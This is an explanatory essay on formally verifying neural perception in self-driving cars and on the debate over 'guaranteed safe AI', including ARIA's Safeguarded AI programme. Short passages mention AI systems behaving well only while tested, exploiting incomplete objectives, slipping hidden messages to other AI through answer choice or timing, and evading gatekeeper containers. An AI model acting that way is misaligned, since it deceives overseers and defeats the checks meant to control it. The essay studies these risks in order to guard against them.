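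Braking for steam can be dangerous. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes hard for steam, and the driver of another car, 20 metres behind at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The cars collide, because the second driver needed a gap of 30 metres. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety the second driver is to blame for following too closely, but the crash would not have happened if the first car had ignored the steam. The engineer could require radar to confirm what the lidar detects, since radar passes through steam. But people reflect radar much more weakly than cars do, so this rule would also make the car ignore some people.

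Salay and Czarnecki also propose a fallback based on height. When the detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car treats the object as a pedestrian if it is under 8 feet tall. They consider it unrealistic to apply this rule to every object, because the car would then treat every litter bin as a pedestrian, but they think it is useful in doubtful cases because it still excludes tall objects. However, the fallback doesn't run if the detector confidently mistakes a person for something else.

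In some situations the car has to know what an object is. Salay and Czarnecki mention a car that can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to choose between them. More commonly, the car needs to predict how an object will move. They note that a person's intentions are unknown, so the car should plan more cautiously around people than around objects whose motion depends only on physical laws.

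Suppose a woman and a litter bin are side by side at the kerb, 1.5 metres from a car's path, and the car is 15 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second. One second later, the woman could be in its path, with the car 5 metres away and unable to stop in time. The car may hit her if it treats both as bins, but if it treats both as people, it has to slow down for every bin on the street.

### The crash in Tempe

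On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the car's software interpreted her in the final seconds.

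| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | changes several times between vehicle and other | changes between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
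| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Without them it could not tell that she was moving, so it predicted she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software expected her to travel along her lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

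The sensors had detected her early enough. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second and was roughly 110 metres away when they first detected her. At that speed, with the same response time and braking as before, the distance formula requires 54 metres. But the formula applies to something in the car's path, and the software didn't place her there until 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 30 metres away.

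The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response by one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve unnecessarily.

The crash had other causes too. Uber kept the car's factory-fitted automatic braking disabled while its own system was driving. The human operator was looking at a phone instead of watching the road, which the safety board determined was the probable cause. The board also listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

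A proof that the car avoids every pedestrian on its list would not have protected Herzberg, because the software never listed her as one. The case gives some support to rules about "any object", since software that tracked her positions regardless of how it classified her could have predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changes. A position history would not help with the woman standing beside the litter bin, because she has not moved yet.

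### Contracts for imperfect perception

If a proof has to assume something about perception, engineers can at least state the assumption precisely and measure how often it holds. The simplest form is a fixed limit on the error, which researchers call a perception contract. For example, if the measured distance is never wrong by more than 1 metre, a car that keeps a measured distance of 18.35 metres has a true distance of at least 17.35 metres. But no such limit holds when a detector misses a person completely. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, point out that such contracts can't be used to determine how safe the system is when perception violates them. Their method uses probabilities instead.

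They applied it to TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images, in an experimental Boeing system that follows the centre line. The analysis works as follows:

1. Five ranges of position and three of heading give 15 possible states.
2. The researchers count TaxiNet's answers on images recorded in each state, which gives the probability of each answer in that state.
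3. The controller and the aircraft's motion determine which state follows each answer. This produces a Markov chain, a model in which the current state fixes the probability of every possible next state.
4. A program calculates the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the centre line or more than 35 degrees off course.

Because the method uses only the network's outputs, it works for networks of any size. The images still need correct labels, which here are positions and headings. For a pedestrian detector, someone would have to label the people in them.

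TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. In one state, the aircraft was to one side of the centre line but pointing roughly straight ahead. TaxiNet identified this state correctly in 125 dark images, but in 765 others it placed the aircraft near the centre line and turned to one side.

Watson and colleagues calculated the risk over two periods of 20 steps each, for an aircraft with at least a 90% probability of starting near the centre line and pointing roughly straight.

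| First period | Second period | Worst-case probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 3.0% |
| bright | dark | 32.3% |
| dark | bright | 36.8% |
| dark | dark | 55.1% |
| all images pooled | all images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure ignores lighting, so it is ten times too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones. A pedestrian detector's average error rate could mislead in the same way if most of the test images were taken in daylight.

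The researchers also derived a rule for longer journeys. If the risk in the first period is at most ε, and each period leaves the aircraft in a condition that keeps the next period's risk at or below ε, the total risk over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. They showed that ε can be 1% for repeated bright periods, which limits the total risk to 9.6% over ten periods and 63% over a hundred. For bright and dark periods in any order, the smallest ε they report is 30.6%, which gives a limit of 97% over ten periods, though the true risk may be much lower.

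The other case study uses a simulated model race car. Its controller provably completes any combination of straights and turns if the car starts facing straight ahead and perception is perfect. With the trained perception network, the worst-case risk of a collision or a missed time limit was 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns.

Watson and colleagues warn that readers should take the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are simplified. In the Markov chain, the chance of an error depends only on the current state and the conditions, so an error in one image doesn't make the same error more likely in the next. This simplification matters particularly for pedestrians. Suppose a detector misses a person in one image out of ten. If the errors are independent, it misses the person in five images in a row one time in 100,000. If it misses the person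 because of a dark coat, which stays dark in every image, it may miss them in all five images one time in ten.

### When conditions change

A contract measured in one environment may fail in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) account for this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* by attaching a second probability to the guarantee. They replace each probability in the model with a range wide enough to cover the uncertainty from a limited sample. A program then finds the lowest probability of a safe run that these ranges allow. When the system moves to a new environment, the researchers collect data there and estimate how likely the new probabilities are to fall within the old ranges. The result has the form "with confidence 70%, a run is safe with probability at least 58%".

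In a simulated test, an agent had to reach a target using noisy estimates of the target's position. In the original environment, the guaranteed probability of success was 58%, although every simulated run succeeded. On four new datasets from that environment, the confidence that the model still applied was between 65% and 78%. The researchers then added a constant error to the position estimates in ten further environments. The success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence was zero in all ten.

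So the method detected every large change. The researchers left out smaller ones because they could not clearly classify those environments as familiar or changed. A camera lens that slowly gets dirty would cause small changes like these at first. The confidence figure is also a median over all the states, so up to half of them may fit the model less well. If people are hard to detect in only a few states, such as at dusk near a school, the median may not show it.

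Peper and colleagues also tested a car that has to climb a hill using camera images, and obtained a guarantee of 99.91%. They report this figure for two starting points, both close to the goal, with the car already moving towards it at or near top speed. They call scaling the most obvious limitation of their method, since even these small problems need models with about 16,000 and 23,000 transitions.

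As an example of a safety requirement, they give the rule that once a car has detected a pedestrian ahead, it has to come to a complete stop in no more than 5 seconds. In their notation, it is:

G (pedestrian ⟹ F[0,5] [speed = 0])

G means "always", and F[0,5] means "at some time within the next 5 seconds". The formula treats "pedestrian" as a true-or-false value and does not specify how the car obtains it. If the car never observes a pedestrian, it satisfies the rule without braking. The formula also contains no distance, so a car that hits the pedestrian after one second and stops after four satisfies it.

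### From the network's numbers to the car's position

Some networks control the steering or the brakes instead of recognising objects. Engineers can often specify what such a network should do, but they still have to connect a proof about the network to a proof about the vehicle. Cordeiro and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to do this the embedding gap. Vehicle requirements describe speeds, distances and switches, whereas a network receives and returns lists of numbers. For example, a switch might be 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". A verifier that allows the whole range from 0 to 1 also has to check values such as 0.97, which match no switch position. Allowing only 0 and 1 avoids this, but the extra cases make verification much slower.

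Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, present a specification language designed to close this gap. They divide the proof into three parts:

1. The trained network has a certain property, stated in terms of its own inputs and outputs.
2. Any network with that property also has a property stated in physical units, once software converts its inputs and outputs.
3. Any controller with the physical property keeps the whole vehicle safe.

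Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a crosswind. A small network takes the current and previous sensor readings of the car's position across the road and returns a change in sideways velocity. The claim is that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres.

The third part of the proof can be followed by hand. Let p be the car's distance from the centre line, with one side counted as negative, and let q be its value one step earlier. If nothing changed, the car would move by p − q again and reach 2p − q. The controller adds a correction c, and the change in the wind moves the car by at most 1 metre, so the next position is within 1 metre of 2p − q + c. The controller doesn't know p and q, only the readings x and y. Since each reading is wrong by at most 0.25 metres, 2x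 − y differs from 2p − q by at most 0.75 metres. The controller therefore has to satisfy this condition:

if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2x − y| < 1.25

The car's next position is then less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 metres from the centre, so it is still on the road. The same argument applies at every later step. Daggitt and colleagues proved this part in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

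The network doesn't receive x and y in metres. Other software first converts the range from −4 to 4 metres into the range from 0 to 1. If x₀ and x₁ are the converted readings, the condition on the network becomes:

if x₀ and x₁ lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then 2.75 < c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25

An engineer can compare the first condition with the width of the road, but would probably not notice a mistake in the second. The *Vehicle* software produces the second condition from the first and passes it to a neural network verifier, Marabou. It then gives Marabou's result to Agda for the proof about the car. A stored fingerprint of the network file makes the Agda proof fail if somebody retrains the network. Agda does not check the proof about the network, and Daggitt and colleagues are looking for ways to let it do so. *Vehicle* can also turn the same specification into a training objective.

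They call the car a toy example and write that their approach isn't easily applicable to computer vision, which lacks a suitable specification. The 0.25-metre limit on sensor error is an assumption in W, so the proof doesn't cover sensors with larger errors.

### Proofs about the whole control loop

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of tools that verify a network together with the machine it controls. The network's output moves the machine, which changes the network's next input, so a tool has to calculate everything that could happen over several seconds. The 2026 comparison covered four tools and 12 benchmarks.

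The benchmark closest to a road requirement is a cruise control system. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the acceleration of a car travelling at about 30 metres per second, some 79 to 100 metres behind another car. The car in front suddenly slows down. For the next 5 seconds, the gap must stay above 10 + 1.4v metres, where v is the speed of the car behind. At 30 metres per second, that is 52 metres. CORA, one of the four tools, proved the property in 3.2 seconds.

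CORA attempted 23 instances across the 12 benchmarks. It proved 14, one of them only for a smaller range of starting positions, showed that 7 were false, and left 2 open. In one of the open instances, a spacecraft approaches another to dock. The simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's bounds on the spacecraft's position grew too quickly to prove anything.

In a benchmark where a robot has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained the standard way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained using whole sets of inputs.

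None of the 12 benchmarks includes a camera, and the controller instead receives quantities such as distance, speed and angle. The runway proof did include the camera's view, but only for images its generator could draw. For a car with a real camera, engineers would have to combine a proof about the control loop with a contract for perception. Suppose they prove that the car stops for every person whose distance it measures to within 1 metre, and tests suggest that perception misses this accuracy for one person in 10,000. If the other assumptions hold, the car would then hit at most about one in 10,000 of the people in its path. That failure rate would come from counting errors on labelled examples, not from the proof, and it might be different on a darker street.

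## From "pedestrian" to "harm": the dispute over guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a vehicle holds only under stated assumptions about its sensors, its brakes and the people around it. Some researchers want the same kind of proof for AI systems in general, including ones that write software, run power grids or design molecules. They would have to prove that a system satisfies some version of "do no harm".

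"Harm" is harder to specify than "pedestrian". Everyone agrees that an adult crossing an empty street is a pedestrian, and the engineer only lacks a way to express that as a condition on pixels. People disagree about harm even when they know all the facts, for example when a newspaper prints a true story that ends somebody's career. Harm also depends on what happens later. The same advice about fasting may help one reader and injure another who has diabetes, so a verifier would need a description of the consequences as well as a definition of harm.

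A capable system also tends to exploit whatever its designers left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, models a designer who cares about L attributes of the world but gives the system an objective that covers only J of them. Under certain conditions, optimising that objective without limit makes the overall outcome arbitrarily bad. Suppose a car has 2 metres of free space to divide between an oncoming lorry and a cyclist. If the objective counts only the distance to the lorry, the best plan leaves the cyclist no space, while a less capable planner might leave half a metre by accident.

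### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of approaches with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in terms of that model.
- A verifier produces a guarantee, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

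In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model holds the assumptions W and the safety specification is the requirement R. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" that ranks driving rules by priority, and a smaller set for a backup system to follow when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. The world model would cover other road users, the weather and the car's parts, and engineers would learn some of it from data. Monitors would check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold.

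The word "guarantee" covers more than proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Low on the scale | In the middle | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
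| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 1: a pool of human judges | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks stand for some concepts | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 5: an automated search for failures that also looks at internal states | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough to read |

The generator that drew runway images would be at about level 1 on the first scale, and the specification networks of Xie and colleagues would be at level 4 on the second. Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

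They also show how an error in the world model weakens a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this minimum is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The proof is the same in both cases, and somebody has to estimate ε from experience.

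### The case for requiring guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing cannot provide enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI had tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. And tests need enormous samples to rule out rare failures. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a car that drives a million miles safely probably fails less than once per million miles. Even that overstates the evidence, since a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one.

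Proponents of guaranteed safe AI compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This improvement is good evidence for mathematical models but weaker evidence for proofs of safety, because engineers use models to estimate loads and then add a safety margin, and some bridges still fall.

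Other benefits do not depend on certainty. An explicit specification gives regulators and the public something to dispute. Rival companies or governments could check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. Developers could also reuse a specification and world model for the next AI system, whereas they have to repeat thorough tests each time.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had gone further, calling proof the only path that guarantees safe control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem, and a simple program can check its proofs. The paper therefore proposes that the machines AI acts through should require proofs. A computer chip would run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Drones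 and DNA synthesisers would likewise operate only with a proof of safety.

They expect that most powerful programs in use would not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Networks would discover methods, which AI tools would turn into ordinary code with proofs. That might remove the need to prove things about learned weights, but the specification would still be missing.

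Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into finding the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They describe the last two steps as the hard ones and want people to keep control of the specification, with AI assistance. They postpone requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" and start with ones that are easy to state, such as preventing anyone from logging in to a computer without valid credentials.

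The phrase "only path" is less informative than it sounds. If a guarantee means a proof, then only proofs provide guarantees, but a system without a proof won't necessarily fail. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore also argue that a hostile AGI would very likely find any weakness that no proof rules out. Their argument also applies to weaknesses outside the model that the proof is about. As Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

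### What the critics object to

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers two critics at length. One, Andrew Dickson, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that the physical world is not one. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a verifier could derive what a machine will do. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified properties of its onboard software, but nobody had proved that the craft would land, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the program.

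Dickson's second argument is that even with complete rules, a prediction needs data about the starting conditions, and nobody can measure a human body or a city in enough detail to provide it. The third is that a buyer can check a proof about a machine without knowing whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

The other critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million developers use. He supports formal verification as one method among several. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verifiers can handle, and that proofs about real numbers do not apply to the rounded numbers in a computer.

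His main objection is to the division into three parts. Someone who proves a system safe relative to a world model still has to convince others that the model matches the world, so the proof has only moved the problem. He would prefer researchers to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. His example is the DNA synthesiser. To prove that a sequence is safe for humans, biologists would need to know what all human DNA and RNA does, which they don't know.

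Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that the world will settle for verified tools instead of general AI. Explicit software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying it out.

### Does a theorem rule out a specification of harm?

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, makes the stronger claim that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept like "harm" is necessarily incomplete. The paper is a short summary of research in progress that states two theorems without their proofs and proposes a programme of work on hardware.

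The theorem about harm uses information theory. Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful, and I the AI's specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain O is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young states that if H(O) is greater than zero, then

I(O; I) < H(O)

In general, information theory shows only that the information a specification provides about the truth is less than or equal to H(O). The two are equal exactly when the specification determines the truth. If harm and no harm are equally likely, H(O) is 1 bit, and a specification that is always right also provides 1 bit. Young excludes this case by assuming that the concept is external to the specification in a way that always loses information. That assumption is plausible for harm, but it is nearly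 the same as the conclusion, so the theorem restates the worry in mathematical form without giving a new reason to believe it.

Young also proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of alignment. In the example, a specification that is right 90% of the time in both harmful and harmless cases scores 0.53. One that is always wrong scores a perfect 1, because reversing its answers would recover the truth. One that forbids everything scores 0, though it would prevent any harm the system's actions could cause. Incompleteness in this sense is therefore a poor indicator of danger, since a cautious specification can be incomplete and still safe.

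The other theorem is that checking whether a set of ambiguous terms has a consistent interpretation is NP-complete. Young concludes that any system that makes such judgements quickly must rely on shortcuts that leave some cases unverified. That doesn't follow for every practical case, since verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and solvers still settle all the standard aircraft problems. The hardware proposal is to limit a robot's speed, force and reach physically, whatever its software does. Such limits are easy to state, but they don't prevent every harm, because a robot that can lift a patient can also drop one.

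### Conservative bounds

Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but denies that the model has to be exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the real value is 20 or 49. Ammann calls this a sound overapproximation. It applies the idea behind abstract interpretation to the world instead of a program. The model doesn't have to specify a quantity's exact value, so nobody has to measure every starting condition.

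This is a good answer to Dickson's argument about data and to the demand for a complete set of rules, but it does not answer Hatfield-Dodds. An analyser for ordinary code can prove that its intervals contain every possible value because the programming language has exact rules, but nobody can prove in the same way that a bound on human behaviour contains everything people will do. Engineers can only widen the bound, and it may then be too wide to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving safety for a whole set of possible human behaviours, but if that set includes a person stepping out at any moment from behind a van, the car has to pass the van at about 7 km/h.

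Ammann's answer on DNA has the same strengths and weaknesses. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to model each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, in a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius, without simulating a whole body. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus is harmless. But the test would forbid some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says the full proposal is too hard for current capabilities. The test also covers only infection, and a sequence that encodes a toxin can be dangerous without belonging to any virus.

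In a comment on Ammann's article, Omohundro offers a simpler version in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the synthesiser only has to prove that it makes nothing else. This fully meets the objection about unknown biology, since the machine compares a sequence with a list and never evaluates harm. It is also narrower than the proposal Hatfield-Dodds criticised. The 2023 paper described an AI that would not produce biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", whereas here the board decides what is safe, by ordinary scientific judgement.

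A list works for DNA because a machine can reject anything not on it, and the customer can wait for approval. A car can't use a list of approved camera images because almost every image it receives is new, and stopping at each one would keep it from driving.

Ammann also proposes monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup system when they differ. Hatfield-Dodds replied, in another comment, that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is unfair to a conditional guarantee, because the monitor checks the assumptions the proof depends on. But the monitor can only help if it detects a mismatch early enough, and it would be too late if the first sign of a wet road were the car failing to stop.

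### Proofs about the container

Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds on the size of neural networks. Guaranteed safe AI does not require proofs about the weights of a large model. Omohundro describes a "gatekeeper" between the model and the world. The model can run any computation, but it must deliver its solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the solution if the check fails.

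This reply succeeds because people can check the model's answer without understanding how the model found it, just as they can check a student's proof without knowing how the student found it. But the check works only if someone can specify which effects of the answer are acceptable, so all the difficulty is now in the specification and the world model.

A safe-looking answer might still carry a hidden message, such as one to another AI system. Ammann would therefore require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The model can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 answers are acceptable, the choice among them can convey 10 bits. Sorting a list of different numbers has only one correct answer, but planning a delivery route usually has many acceptable ones, so Ammann would allow limited choice for tasks like route planning. Timing could also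 carry information, and the gatekeeper would have to control that separately.

For machines that act continuously, Ammann describes pairing an advanced controller, which runs the machine, with a simple, trusted backup. The verifier only has to show that for the next two steps or so, the backup could still bring the machine to safety, rather than prove that the advanced controller is safe forever. In a car, the learned planner could make any maneuver that left the backup able to brake in time. This shortens the proof considerably and replaces "safe" with "recoverable", which is easier to define, but the backup would still have to detect where the people are.

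Cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware partly answer Dickson's question about the machine on the table. The signatures can tie a proof to a particular program, and the hardware can report which program it is running. Ammann acknowledges that somebody then has to trust the hardware.

### Narrow domains

Ammann also says the approach suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not problems that depend on what individual people do. Ammann does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Dalrymple and colleagues had already described how hard it would be to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Requiring it never to give advice that it "believes" is harmful would not help much, since nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a network.

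In narrow areas, an engineer can replace "harm" with a list of states to avoid, such as a power line carrying more current than it can bear. Ammann adds that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, and that turning intentions into objectives is also a problem for most other approaches to AI safety.

Most of Dickson's objections are weak against this version. Hatfield-Dodds's reply to it is the best argument on the critics' side. He says advocates describe closed, well-understood areas when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but general AI when they explain why it is needed. The general systems that cause the most concern talk to people and act on open-ended instructions, and Ammann's concession excludes much of what they do. A container also protects only against the AI inside it. Omohundro writes that control would be simpler if dangerous AI needed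 enormous data centres, but he fears that models small enough for a phone may be able to cause harm.

### AI-written proofs and AI-written specifications

Advocates have long expected AI to make proofs easier to produce, and results so far support them. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a system from OpenAI that proved 56.5% of the theorems in a standard collection in 2020, and one from Meta that reached 82.6% in 2022. Ammann reported in early 2025 that success rates on miniF2F, a collection of formally stated mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% within a year. These gains weaken the argument that formal verification must fail because proofs take too much skilled labour.

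But every problem in these collections has an exact formal statement before an AI starts work on it. Progress on them helps with the code of a compiler or a login system, where engineers can write the requirement, but it doesn't help anyone write a requirement that is missing. Better provers can even make a bad specification more dangerous, because a system that searches for any program with a valid proof may find the equivalent of the student's sorting program that always returned 1, 2, 3.

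AI systems can also write specifications, though it is harder to measure how well. In the benchmark *Verina* (2025), Zhe Ye and colleagues gave language models 189 programming tasks described in English and asked for code, specifications and proofs in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and correct specifications for 51.0%, but its success rate for proofs was only 3.6%. Models have improved a great deal since then, especially at proofs, so these figures are a poor guide to what today's models can do.

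The researchers judged whether a specification was correct by comparing it with one they already had. Nobody has a reference specification of "pedestrian" in pixels, or of "harm", to compare an AI's attempt with. Singh and colleagues checked 100 X-ray reports translated into logic by hand and found no mistakes, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, and the model only had to fill in a fixed list of yes-or-no values.

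Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI system could help people write a specification by proposing two versions and finding a case on which they differ. A person could then decide which version is right. If one draft defines an obstacle as anything more than 30 centimetres high and another has no minimum height, the system might show the engineer a person lying in the road, whom only the second draft would count as an obstacle. This could greatly improve requirements about scenes and vehicles, because people can judge such cases and read the resulting rule. It would work less well for harm, since reviewers may disagree about a case or fail to foresee its consequences.

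### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the programme's aim as building a "gatekeeper" AI to keep other AI agents within agreed limits, for example while they balance an electricity grid or plan clinical trials.

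The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025 the agency cancelled the part that would have given £18 million to a single organisation to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

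The agency then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that assumption had proved false. A gatekeeper cannot restrain a model that anyone can run without it. Existing projects on physical systems continue to their scheduled end. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

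Ammann is now the director, and Dalrymple is an adviser. *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, presents Dalrymple as having publicly changed his mind, with a lower estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe (5%) and a new interest in whether AI systems can become wise.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, describes an international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. It also says that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the problem moves, but Ammann treats this as a reason to build better tools for people to write and audit specifications. The programme also funds work on how the people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks.

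ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call for proposals is open. Under the agency's funding rules, teams work in eight-week cycles, state which attacks they are defending against, and hand each verified system to a separate team that tries to break it. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

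Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" in early 2025 and asked for a demonstration. These projects may provide one, but it would be in software security, where the critics already expected formal methods to help. Dalrymple himself suggested a verified firewall for the connections that control power grids and water systems. Engineers can specify that such a firewall must block any message without valid credentials. The proof would not cover whether a properly authorised message opens the wrong valve, because that depends on the water system.
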